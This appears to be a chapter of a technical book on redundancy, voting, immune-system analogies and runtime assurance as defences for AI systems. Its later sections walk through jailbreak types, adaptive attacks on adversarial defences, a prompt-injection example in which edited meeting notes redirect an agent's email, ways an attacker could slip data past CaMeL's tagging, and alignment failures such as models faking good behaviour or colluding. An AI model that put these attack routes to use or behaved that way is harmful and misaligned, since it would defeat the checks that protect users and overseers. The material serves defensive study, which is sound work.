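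The critics may have been right that stricter methods would reduce shared failures, but they had no data to show it. One of them made a better argument about what counts as a failure, which was that a vote gives a wrong result only if most versions make the same mistake, since otherwise the system can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson counted every case in which most versions failed, because a system that must keep running can't use a missing answer. Their definition suits a flight controller, but a railway can stop its trains when the versions disagree, so the critic's definition suits it better.

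Voting still cut the average failure rate from 700 in a million for one version to 40 in a million for a vote of three. If the versions had failed independently, the rate for three would have been at most about 1.5 in a million. A designer who relied on that figure would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 25. Butler and Finelli pointed out that, for the most demanding systems, no practical amount of testing can show that versions fail independently.

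Language models have made it easier to produce many versions of a program from one specification, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun using them this way. If one model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than the 27 students' programs did.

### Codes for class labels

An image classifier normally has one output for each label. Written as bits, its ideal outputs for ten labels are 1000000000, 0100000000 and so on. Any two of these differ in only two places, so this code can't correct even one error. Error-correcting output codes give each label a longer codeword and train a yes-or-no classifier for each bit. The predicted label is the one whose codeword is nearest to the bits these classifiers output.

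Song, Kang and Tay (2021), in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, give a small example with three labels and four networks, each of which supplies one bit of the codeword:

| Label | Codeword |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1010 |
| 1 | 1101 |
| 2 | 0001 |

The codeword for label 0 differs from each of the other two in three places, so one wrong bit on a picture of label 0 does no harm. But the third and fourth networks both separate label 0 from the other two labels, with opposite output bits, so an alteration that fools one will probably fool both. If it does, the bits read 1001, which is one place away from each wrong label's codeword and two from the right one.

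Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, used codes whose codewords differ in exactly half their positions, close to the maximum that Plotkin's bound allows. Their 32-bit code has a distance of 16 and corrects any seven errors. They divided the bits among four separate networks to make the errors less correlated, but an attacker who completely fools one network can flip eight bits, one more than the code is guaranteed to correct.

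On CIFAR-10, Verma and Swami reported that the 32-bit version labelled 57% of images correctly under a standard gradient attack with pixel changes of up to about 8/255, compared with 47% for a well-known adversarially trained network. Their method also kept its accuracy on ordinary images and needed no adversarial training. They acknowledged in a footnote that the noise in coding theory is random and an attacker's changes are not, but thought their results justified the comparison.

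Tramèr and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), doubted a result in which a defence appeared to label nearly 40% of images correctly even when an attacker could change every pixel by half its range. A change that large can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so the attack must have been failing for some reason other than the defence's robustness. They found that the program passed its outputs through a series of functions that made the calculation numerically unstable, so the attack had no useful gradient to follow.

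They removed those functions and used a different loss, which brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five random starts for each, brought it below 5%. Two other defences that combined several networks did no better. Accuracy fell from a reported 48% to zero for one, and to 1.5% for the other, a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers at different precisions.

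Song and colleagues later chose codes that make the networks' tasks more different, and trained the networks together to keep them diverse. They reported that their method was up to 17 percentage points more accurate under attack on CIFAR-10 than Verma and Swami's. However, they too relied on well-known attacks for testing, and the earlier defence had looked strong against those.

The code corrects up to seven wrong bits, as the theorem guarantees. But the threat model limits how far the pixels can change, and the theorem doesn't limit how many bits a small pixel change can flip. Verma and Swami reasonably argued that an attacker would have to move the networks' outputs further, and so would need a larger change to the image. But that larger change can still be invisible if the outputs are very sensitive to the pixels.

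### Faults inside the network

Error-correcting codes are much better suited to faults in the hardware that runs a network, such as a damaged memory cell, because these faults usually affect a limited number of values and aren't chosen to do the most harm.

In *CodNN*, Raviv, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove a guarantee for simple neurons whose inputs and outputs are all $+1$ or $-1$. In one example, the neuron computes the sign of $x_1+x_2-x_3$. They add a fourth input, $r=x_1x_2x_3$, and compute the sign of $x_1+x_2-x_3+r$ instead. For the inputs $1,-1,1$, the extra input is $-1$ and the sum is $-2$. If any one of the four inputs goes missing, the sum becomes $-1$ or $-3$, so the sign is still right. Losing one input also leaves the sign right for every other combination of inputs. In their general result, an input with the wrong sign counts as two missing inputs towards the limit on errors.

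Real networks mostly use continuous numbers, which repetition protects less well. If each of $N$ copies of a value has independent noise of size $\sigma$, averaging them reduces the noise only to $\sigma/\sqrt N$, whereas a vote on bits makes errors exponentially rarer. Zlokapa and colleagues adapted the code by which grid cells in mammals' brains represent an animal's position. Each group of cells records only the remainder when the position is divided by that group's spacing. With spacings of 3 and 5, for example, position 7 gives remainders of 1 and 2. Adding more spacings provides redundancy, which makes the chance of an error fall exponentially.

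They proved that this gives neural networks a threshold like von Neumann's. If the noise in each neuron and the failure rate of its connections are both low enough, a network of faulty neurons can carry out a logical calculation of any length with as little error as desired. The number of neurons grows only slightly faster than the length of the calculation. They estimate that real neurons are within these limits, even though about half of their signals fail to reach the next neuron. It is unknown whether brains compute this way.

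*Repair Brain Damage* (Lu, Cho et al., 2026) protects a network's weights without adding any new ones. The method slightly adjusts the trained weights so that they satisfy a set of equations. One of these equations makes a layer's outputs before the activation function always sum to zero, so a nonzero sum indicates an error. A program then searches for the corrections with the smallest total size that make all the equations hold again.

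The method was tested by adding large random errors to randomly chosen weights. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier held steady with up to 210 of the 5,120 weights in its last layer corrupted. The accuracy of a smaller network for handwritten digits hardly changed with 210 errors among the about 200,000 weights in its first layer.

This method also assumes that the faults are random. Lu and colleagues note that, under general conditions, an error has essentially no chance of satisfying the equations by accident. Someone who could choose the errors might add a number to one weight and subtract the same number from another in the same column. The outputs would still sum to zero, so the check would miss the change. None of these codes would help against an adversarial example either, because a network gives it the wrong label even when the weights contain no errors.

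### Voting on every step

Long tasks have the same problem as long calculations on faulty gates. A language model that makes a mistake on 0.2% of steps will almost certainly fail a million-step task if every step has to be right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that addresses this by taking a vote on each step.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model. Each call gave the model the current position and the rule for finding the next move, and the model had to return only that move. The program repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then went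 on to the next step. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these suggested that the model's reasoning had gone wrong and that it was more likely to repeat the same mistake.

If each answer is wrong with probability $q$, and all wrong answers agree with each other, the chance that the wrong answer gets $k$ votes ahead first is

$$\frac{q^k}{q^k+(1-q)^k}$$

The next table applies this formula to the 20-disc puzzle, assuming independent answers and an error rate of 0.2%, which is close to the model's measured rate.

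| Lead required | Chance that a step goes wrong | Expected wrong steps | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 500 | 2,097 | Practically none |
| 2 votes | 4 in a million | 4.2 | 1.5% |
| 3 votes | 8 in a billion | 0.008 | 99.2% |

MAKER completed all the moves without an error. Longer tasks need few extra votes, since each one makes a wrong step about 500 times less likely.

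The puzzle suited the method very well because the model already had the right strategy, every step had one correct answer, and the program could count votes by checking whether two moves were identical. Two good paragraphs of a report rarely match word for word, so voting on them requires a judge, which can also be wrong.

Voting also increases errors on any step where the model is usually wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance of error to 77%. One such step among a million would probably make the whole run fail, but it would change the average error rate far too little to notice.

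### Failures that alignment techniques share

AI developers increasingly rely on several imperfect safety measures at once, an approach known as defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026; preprint 2025) explains why the value of this approach depends on how correlated the measures' failures are. If ten measures each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together in only one in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten will fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add nothing.

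Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making AI systems pursue the goals people intend:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where another model does the judging according to written principles
- weak-to-strong generalisation, which trains a strong model with a weaker supervisor
- debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge
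- representation engineering, which finds and alters the activations linked to concepts such as honesty
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs

They then considered seven conditions that might make a technique fail, and judged which techniques each condition would affect.

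| Condition | Techniques judged vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early on to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
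| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Developers can't or won't accept the extra cost | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest to add to current training, but they have almost the same weaknesses, so using all three would protect much less than three independent defences would. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. Both are still vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, and the voting example showed how one shared fault can dominate the overall risk.

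The table records the judgement of two researchers, who call it exploratory. Some entries are debatable. For example, the researchers mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, although their own discussion says it may be prone to both. Two techniques can also be vulnerable to the same condition without failing on the same occasions, just as an input could be difficult for two of Knight and Leveson's programs but make only one of them fail. To measure how often safety techniques fail together, researchers would need to test many of them on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson did with their programs.

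### When the comparison holds

Error correction needs a limit on the number of errors, stated in the units the code protects. Some defences against attackers have such a limit. In the token-masking method described earlier, an attacker who replaces three words can affect only the votes from fragments containing those words, and the number of those votes can be calculated. Verma and Swami's defence lacked such a limit, but a verifier could supply one. If the verifier proved for a particular photograph that at least 25 of the 32 bits stay correct under any pixel change within the radius, the code would guarantee the label.

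Error correction also requires a known set of legitimate messages, and somebody has to add the redundancy before the errors occur. Nobody encodes the photographs that a car's camera takes or the requests that people type into a chatbot. Raviv and colleagues recognised this difficulty and imagined adding extra markings to stop signs, so that a car could still read a sign with a sticker on it. This might work for road signs, which a government controls, but pedestrians and overturned lorries will not carry such markings.

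Finally, the errors must be independent enough that most components are right when some are wrong. Even complete independence on ordinary inputs is not enough against an attacker who chooses the inputs and needs only one to work. If three filters each miss 1% of attacks independently, one attack in a million gets past all three. About a hundred of the 100 million jailbreak variants in FAR.AI's toolkit would then work.

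## What immune systems teach about defence

Error correction needs a known set of valid messages and a limit on the number of errors. Animals survive most infections without either. Their bodies have no list of the pathogens they will meet, and pathogens keep changing. Computer scientists have borrowed ideas from immunity since the 1990s, with mixed results.

### How the body responds to infection

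Skin and mucous membranes keep out most pathogens. The innate immune system attacks those that get through, quickly and in much the same way whatever they are. The adaptive immune system is slower but more specific. Its main cells, B cells and T cells, carry receptors that bind to antigens, the molecular pieces the body uses to recognise a pathogen. Each cell has its own type of receptor.

The body builds these receptors by combining stretches of DNA at random, so some fit pathogens it has never encountered and others fit its own molecules. T cells mature in the thymus, an organ in the chest, where cells that react strongly to the body's own molecules usually die in a process called negative selection.

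When an antigen fits a surviving cell's receptor, the cell multiplies. B cells also mutate as they divide, and those that bind the antigen best divide most. Some of the successful cells persist as memory cells, so the body responds faster if the same pathogen returns.

### Dividing a limited defence

A body can carry only so many immune cells, so having more receptors for one pathogen means having fewer for others. In *How a well-adapted immune system is organized*, Mayer, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2014) worked out how to divide receptors among pathogens so that infections cause the least harm on average.

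Let $Q_a$ be the probability that the next infection comes from pathogen $a$, and $P_a$ the share of receptors that recognise it. In the simplest case, each receptor recognises only one pathogen. The pathogen meets receptors at random, so it has about $1/P_a$ encounters before one of them recognises it. Meanwhile it multiplies and does harm. If the harm grows as the $k$th power of the number of encounters, the average harm per infection is proportional to $1/P_a^k$. The best division therefore minimises

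$$\sum_a \frac{Q_a}{P_a^k}\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_a P_a=1$$

At the minimum, moving a little defence from one pathogen to another brings no gain. A little extra defence must therefore reduce the expected harm by the same amount $\lambda$ per unit, whichever pathogen it goes to:

$$\frac{kQ_a}{P_a^{k+1}}=\lambda\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P_a\propto Q_a^{1/(1+k)}$$

With $k=1$, the best share of defence for each pathogen is proportional to the square root of its frequency, so a pathogen 10,000 times rarer than another should get only 100 times less defence. As $k$ rises, delay becomes more harmful and defence should be divided more equally. The rarer pathogen should get 10 times less if $k=3$, and only 2.5 times less if $k=9$.

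The square-root rule does much better than the obvious alternatives. Suppose $k=1$ and there are only these two pathogens. Dividing the defence either equally or in proportion to frequency gives an expected harm of 2. The square-root rule spends about 1% of the defence on the rare pathogen and gives an expected harm of 1.02.

The square-root rule still optimises for an average. Under it, the rare pathogen has about 101 encounters before recognition, and the common one has 1.01. Dividing the defence equally would minimise the worst of these delays. Mayer and colleagues account for severity by multiplying each pathogen's frequency by its virulence, so a pathogen that is 10,000 times rarer but does 10,000 times as much harm gets the same defence as the common one.

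The result is less comforting if an infection does no harm when the body recognises it within $m_0$ encounters and does its full harm otherwise. A very small share of receptors would then hardly ever recognise the pathogen in time, so the best division gives the rarest pathogens no receptors. If the two pathogens are equally harmful, the rare one gets no receptors unless $m_0$ is above about nine.

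A developer could use the same reasoning to divide testing or monitoring among different kinds of misuse. But nobody has good frequency estimates for attacks that have never happened, and an attacker who can see the division will choose the threat with the largest $\mu_a/P_a^k$, where $\mu_a$ is the harm that threat $a$ can do. The best division makes these values equal, so $P_a\propto\mu_a^{1/k}$, which does not depend on past frequency.

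A real receptor recognises many similar antigens. Mayer and colleagues found that the best collection then consists of relatively few, well-spaced types, and that cells can reach it by competing for antigens, without central control. Two individuals with slightly different histories of infection end up with largely different receptors that cover much the same pathogens. A later paper, *How a well-adapting immune system remembers* (2018), found that the body can keep its mix of receptors close to the best one by changing only the numbers of cells that bind strongly to each new pathogen.

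### Detectors for anything unfamiliar

Virus scanners traditionally look for patterns from known viruses, so they miss new ones. In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994), Forrest, Perelson and colleagues instead used negative selection to look for anything unfamiliar. In *Learning from the Immune System*, Somayaji calls this the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer.

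The program splits a protected file into short strings of equal length. It generates random strings, discards any that match a string in the file, and keeps the rest as detectors. From then on it regularly compares the file with the detectors, and a match means the file has changed. Two strings match if they agree in at least $r$ consecutive positions.

In one example, the file is 1011 0111 0011 0000, and two strings match if they have the same digits in at least $r=2$ neighbouring positions. The program discards the random string 1000 because its last three digits match those of 0000. It keeps 1101 as a detector because it matches none of the four strings. If a virus later changes 0000 to 1100, the detector matches the first three digits and the program raises the alarm.

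If the virus changes 0000 to 1000 instead, no detector can catch it. A detector for 1000 would have to start with 10, like the file's 1011, or contain two neighbouring zeros, like 0000, and the program discards all such strings. Generating more random strings would not help, because 1101 is the only possible detector for this file, and it misses four of the 12 strings that are not in the file.

The number of random strings can also grow very quickly. Let $p$ be the chance that two random strings match, and $N$ the number of strings in the file. A random string survives the comparison with the whole file with probability $(1-p)^N$. To miss a random change with probability at most $\beta$, the program must generate about

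$$\frac{-\ln\beta}{p\,(1-p)^N}$$

random strings. With 32-bit strings and $r=8$, $p$ is about 5%, and 46 detectors should catch 90% of random changes to a file of any size. But finding those 46 took about 35,000 random strings for a file of only half a kilobyte, and by the formula a file twice as long would take about 24 million. A stricter matching rule slows this growth. If $p$ is 1/128, the half-kilobyte file needs only about 800 random strings, but the program has to keep and check about 300 detectors.

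In the half-kilobyte experiment, the detectors caught 84.3% of random changes. An attacker who knows the file can instead look for strings that no detector can match. Forrest and colleagues proposed giving each computer its own random detectors, so that an attack that escapes detection on one computer would probably fail on another. However, the undetectable strings depend only on the file and the matching rule, so computers that share both will all miss the same undetectable strings.

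### Autoimmunity and false alarms

The method works only if the file is clean at the start and rarely changes. If a virus is already present, the program discards the detectors that would have caught it. If the owner updates the file, the detectors may flag the update. This is manageable for program files because they rarely change, but people constantly ask chatbots new questions, and a detector for anything unfamiliar would flag many harmless questions.

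The immune system can also mistake healthy tissue for a threat and attack it, as happens in autoimmune disease. In *Learning the principles of T cell antigen discernment*, Bourassa, Achar and colleagues (2025) report that a single foreign antigen can be enough to activate a T cell, yet some cells can display more than 30 million of the body's own antigens without causing any response. This leaves T cells little room for error, since misjudging just one in a million of the body's own antigens would cause about 30 false alarms per cell.

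Damage to the detection machinery can make false alarms more common. Researchers bred 25 strains of mice with changes to the sites where the T cell receptor complex passes on its signal. Mice with fewer working sites developed fatal autoimmune disease in several organs. In a later experiment, T cells with fewer working sites responded more strongly to antigens overall but were much worse at telling strong antigens from weak ones.

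Zhang and colleagues retrained a web-agent detector on attack pages, and it went wrong in a similar way. It blocked every attack in the test but also many harmless pop-ups.

### Antagonism in T cells

T cells distinguish antigens largely by how long they stay bound. Foreign antigens may stay bound only 10 to 100 times as long as some of the body's own antigens, which can be 100,000 times as numerous. After an antigen binds, the receptor goes through a series of $N$ chemical steps, and starts again if the antigen falls off. The signal from $L$ antigens with binding time $\tau$ is therefore roughly proportional to $L\tau^N$. With four steps, an antigen that binds ten times as long produces 10,000 times the signal, but 100,000 of the weaker antigens would together produce ten times as much signal as it does.

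T cells appear to solve this with a brake, in which an earlier step $m$ suppresses the final signal. In a simple model, the output is

$$T=\frac{S_N}{S_m},\qquad S_n=\sum_i L_i\tau_i^n$$

Here $S_n$ is the total signal at step $n$ from all the antigens present. If only one kind of antigen is present, the quantity $L$ cancels and the output is $\tau^{N-m}$, which depends only on binding time. But in a mixture, antigens too weak to cause a response can still apply the brake and suppress the response to a strong one. Biologists call this antagonism. Bourassa and colleagues cite a proof that some antagonism is unavoidable in any system that distinguishes antigens by binding time regardless of quantity.

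Rademaker, Bengio and François (2018), in *Attack and defence in cellular decision-making*, showed that antagonism corresponds mathematically to an adversarial example. They applied the method that Goodfellow and colleagues had used on the panda image to the simplest version of the model, with $N=1$ and $m=0$, where the output is the average binding time. The attack slightly changes how often and how long antigens bind to each receptor. Its main effect is to put a very weak antigen on every empty receptor. One such antigen has little effect, but a T cell has about 30,000 receptors, so together these antigens can pull the average below the threshold, just as many tiny pixel changes add up in an image.

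The next table uses illustrative numbers and a response threshold of 3.

| Antigens present | Output with $N=1$, $m=0$ | Output with $N=2$, $m=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 foreign (binding time 6) | 6 | 6 |
| The same, plus 1,000 very weak (0.1) | 0.64 | 5.16 |
| The same 100, plus 1,000 just below the threshold (2) | 2.36 | 2.92 |

The extra step makes the T cell almost insensitive to very weak antigens, but antigens just below the threshold still block its response. In experiments on real T cells, antigens close to the threshold were also the strongest antagonists. Some researchers have proposed that HIV uses antagonism to escape the immune system.

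Rademaker and colleagues then built a similar defence for a small network that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Before classification, it replaces each pixel value $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1, with

$$\frac{x^5}{x^5+0.5^5}$$

The filter turns a faint pixel value of 0.2 into 0.01 but only raises a bright 0.8 to 0.91. It removed the effect of an attack that changed pixels by 0.2. Attacks that changed a few pixels by a large amount still worked, although the altered digits also looked ambiguous to people. The filter suits handwritten digits, where most pixels are close to black or white, but it would destroy much of the detail in a photograph.

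Bourassa and colleagues suggest that T cells may resist attack partly because they reduce each antigen to very few quantities, mainly its binding time, which leaves a pathogen few ways to fool them. An image classifier has to use thousands of pixel values, so this protection would be hard to copy.

### RAILS

*RAILS* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) copied more of the immune system. It started with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by finding the training images that most resemble it in a network's internal features. An attack can make this classifier fail by moving the image towards training images with the wrong label.

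For each input, RAILS picks the same number of similar training images from every class, so no label starts with an advantage. It copies these images, makes small random changes to the copies, and mixes pixels from pairs in the same class. Images that resemble the input more closely produce more offspring, which keep their parents' label. After several generations, RAILS classifies the input by a vote among the closest 5%. The hope is that offspring from the right class will come closest, because an adversarial image is still only slightly different from an ordinary image of that class.

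The researchers tested RAILS on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN), and two collections of small photographs. The attack in this table repeatedly follows the gradient, as in adversarial training. It could change each pixel by up to 60/255 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other datasets.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, nearest neighbours | Clean accuracy, RAILS | Attacked accuracy, nearest neighbours | Attacked accuracy, RAILS |
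|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.0% | 98.0% | 71.1% | 76.7% |
| SVHN | 93.2% | 90.6% | 35.7% | 48.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 82.0% | 41.7% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.9% | 61.0% | 33.0% | 41.4% |

RAILS gained between 5.6 and 12.6 percentage points of accuracy under attack, but lost 4.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The evolutionary stage accounts for only part of the gain. In a separate test on 2,000 images, switching it off lowered accuracy under attack from 59.2% to 55.7%.

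The attacks were only partly adapted to RAILS. One of the eight targeted the step that finds similar training images, and it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 45.5%. Wang and colleagues describe no attack aimed at the evolutionary stage. The results for AutoAttack, the standard collection of attacks, are also suspicious, because it was stronger than the gradient attack against an ordinary network but slightly weaker against RAILS. The attacks may have been finding weaknesses in the underlying network instead of in the whole defence. The random changes may also have hidden failures from the attacks without removing them.

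RAILS also has a form of memory. It can save the closest 25% of the evolved images and add them to the training data. Adding 3,000 saved images raised a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy on newly attacked digits from 68.3% to 70.6%. The new attacks were of the same kind as the old ones, so this small gain doesn't show that the memory helps against unfamiliar attacks.

### Rapid response to new jailbreaks

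Developers of language models can also learn from attacks after release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether seeing one successful jailbreak was enough to block others like it. They used six types of jailbreak, such as writing a request in a cipher or filling the prompt with examples of a model complying. A separate filter screened the requests to each of three language models.

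For each type of jailbreak, another language model tried to write 1,000 variations that made other harmful requests, much as an immune cell multiplies and mutates after meeting an antigen. The researchers retrained the filter on these variations together with harmless requests. With one example of each type to start from, this reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same types by 99.6%. The success rate of modified attacks, such as ones that used Morse code in place of a simpler cipher, fell by 93.6%.

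With only the original example to learn from, the filter still let through 12% of attacks on average. Training it on 1,000 attempted variations per type cut this to about 1.3%. The system refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, although this may be partly because the filter had trained on harmless requests from the same collection as the test requests.

The researchers prepared the modified attacks in advance, so nobody searched for weaknesses in the retrained filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that attackers might design new attacks around how the defence responds. The method also assumes that someone notices each successful jailbreak afterwards.

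Later experience suggests that a known attack can be blocked. Anthropic's new classifier, for example, stops nearly every use of the reported Fable 5 bypass. But a persistent attacker may find a variant, as happened after the Go program KataGo was trained against ring attacks.

### When the first failure is the last

An immune system can remember an infection only if the body survives it. Immune systems evolved when most infections were survivable, and a species can withstand the deaths of some individuals. A defence that improves only after a catastrophic failure comes too late. Peng and colleagues say rapid response alone may be inadequate when one harmful output can directly cause great damage.

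People have different immune receptors, so a pathogen that gets past one person's defences may fail against another's. Language models mostly lack this protection. Users of a popular chatbot all talk to copies of the same model, so a jailbreak that works for one person will often work for everyone. Attackers can also read about a defence and plan around it, whereas pathogens depend on chance mutations.

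Vaccination prepares the body by exposing it to a harmless version of a pathogen. Adversarial training before release does something similar, but only for the attacks developers manage to find.

One reply is that small attacks may come before large ones. People who discover a jailbreak may first try it on something minor, such as getting the model to swear, or report it for a reward. If developers are watching, they can block it before anyone uses it for something worse. Peng and colleagues list whether small attacks come first among the conditions that decide if rapid response can work. Another is whether most people who find jailbreaks are well-intentioned and use methods similar to those of malicious attackers.

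If that is true, rapid response greatly reduces the number of chances for a catastrophe, because each type of jailbreak gives attackers only a short opportunity. But new types keep appearing. Suppose that for one new type in 100, someone causes a catastrophe before the developer can respond. If the types are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 100 new types is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx63\%$$

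A careful attacker would also try to hide the early, minor uses. If the attacker can practise on a similar model whose weights are public, the first attempt that the developer could notice may be the one that does the harm.

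## Limiting what a failed model can do

Nobody can yet prove that a large model will never fail, and learning from failures comes too late if the first one is a catastrophe. Designers can instead assume that the model will sometimes fail and prove a simpler property of the system around it. For example, an engineer who can't prove that a neural network always drives well may still be able to prove that the car brakes in time whatever the network outputs.

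### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers call this approach runtime assurance, because the checks take place while the machine is running. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it, an unverified controller normally operates the machine while a verified monitor checks whether the machine is about to leave a safe region. If so, a switch transfers control to a simple, verified fallback controller.

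*Certified Control* (2021) distinguishes the safe region $S$, which excludes outcomes such as collisions, from a smaller recovery region $R$. From any state in $R$, the fallback can keep the machine inside $S$. A car travelling at full speed one metre from a wall is in $S$ because it hasn't crashed, but outside $R$ because it can't brake in time. The monitor therefore has to act before the machine leaves $R$.

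Suppose the monitor checks the machine's state $x$ at fixed intervals, and let $T$ be that interval plus the time needed to switch. The monitor may leave the unverified controller in charge only if

$$\text{Reach}(x,T)\subseteq R$$

Here $\text{Reach}(x,T)$ contains every state the machine could enter within time $T$ under any commands at all. If the condition fails at one check, the previous check has already established that the machine will still be in $R$ when the fallback takes over. A safety proof then has three parts:

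- The fallback keeps the machine in $S$ from every state in $R$.
- The monitor never leaves the unverified controller in charge when the condition is false. This requires sensor readings with known errors and valid limits on how fast the machine can move.
- The checks and the switch always finish on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the fallback run correctly in every control cycle.

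In an example with invented numbers, a car approaches an obstacle at 15 metres per second and can brake at 6 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s². The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and switching takes 0.2 seconds, so the network might accelerate for another 0.3 seconds. In that time the car covers 4.6 metres and reaches 15.9 metres per second, and it then needs 21.1 metres to stop. The monitor must step in unless the obstacle is more than 25.7 metres away. A monitor that didn't account for the delay would wait until the obstacle was 18.8 metres away, and the car could hit it at about 33 km/h.

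This calculation uses the distance to the obstacle but not the network's failure probability, so it would hold even for a malicious network. If the monitor gets that distance from the same network that failed to recognise an overturned lorry, the monitor will fail too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the architecture to perception, gives such shared faults as a reason to combine different algorithms or sensors.

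Many good fallback controllers are too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation. In designs of this kind, the system can always return to the last plan it found to be safe. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft flown by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. The safety guarantee therefore depends on the check, which needs an accurate model of how the aircraft fly.

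### CaMeL

An agent that reads email and sends messages can act on the world only by calling tools, such as a function that sends an email. A separate program can check each call before it runs. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) uses such checks to limit prompt injection.

CaMeL builds on a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. He explains how CaMeL works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, but never receives the contents of emails or files. A quarantined model extracts values from those contents but has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the interpreter tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it, and checks these tags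 against a policy before each tool call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address.

| Step in the plan | Who carries it out | What the tags record |
|---|---|---|
| Find the meeting notes | Interpreter | Untrusted file |
| Extract the document's name | Quarantined model | Came from the notes |
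| Extract Bob's address | Quarantined model | Came from the notes |
| Fetch the document | Interpreter | Name came from the notes; list of permitted readers |
| Send the document to the address | Interpreter, after a policy check | Recipient came from the notes |

An attacker who can edit the notes might add an order to forward every file to an outside address. The order can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model never reads the notes. If the attacker instead replaced Bob's address, the plan would send the document to the wrong person, and separating the two models would not prevent this. The policy check prevents it because the new address is not on the document's list of permitted readers, so the interpreter refuses or asks the user.

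A third attack could still work. If the attacker changes the document's name to that of another file Bob is allowed to read, Bob passes the recipient check and gets the wrong file.

### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) state the guarantee in two parts: the agent follows only a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information, and every tool call obeys the policy. Untrusted text can affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but can't add a new one. Unlike a trained defence, this guarantee does not depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is.

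As Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, the guarantee assumes that the user's request is honest. Someone also has to write policies that match what users want, which is a smaller version of the specification problem. Information can also leak indirectly. If the number of times a plan fetches a web page equals a secret number, the page's owner can learn the secret by counting visits.

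In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a leak in how CaMeL tags secret data. Suppose a program sets a flag to "true", and a later line changes it to "false" only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that line, so CaMeL never marks the flag as secret. An email that is sent only when the flag is "true" then reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL has no proof that its tagging catches every such leak.

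Agents complete far fewer tasks under CaMeL, though the size of the drop varies with the setup. Tallam and Miller cite an early completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with prompt injections. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran an adapted version of CaMeL, and none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a less restrictive system, completed 59. In a rerun on AgentDojo's banking tasks, Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness. A completion rate measured without those checks therefore reflects only the tasks lost to enforcing the first part of the guarantee.

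The design doesn't work for requests whose steps are given in untrusted text. If a user asks the agent to do whatever the landlord's latest email says, the privileged model can't plan the steps without reading the email.

### Later versions of CaMeL

Garby and colleagues built a programming language for agents and proved, with the proof checker Lean, that its tags track information correctly. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks with its checks on as CaMeL did with its checks off, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The theorem covers information flow and allows exceptions that the programmer declares explicitly, so it doesn't imply that every benchmark attack fails.

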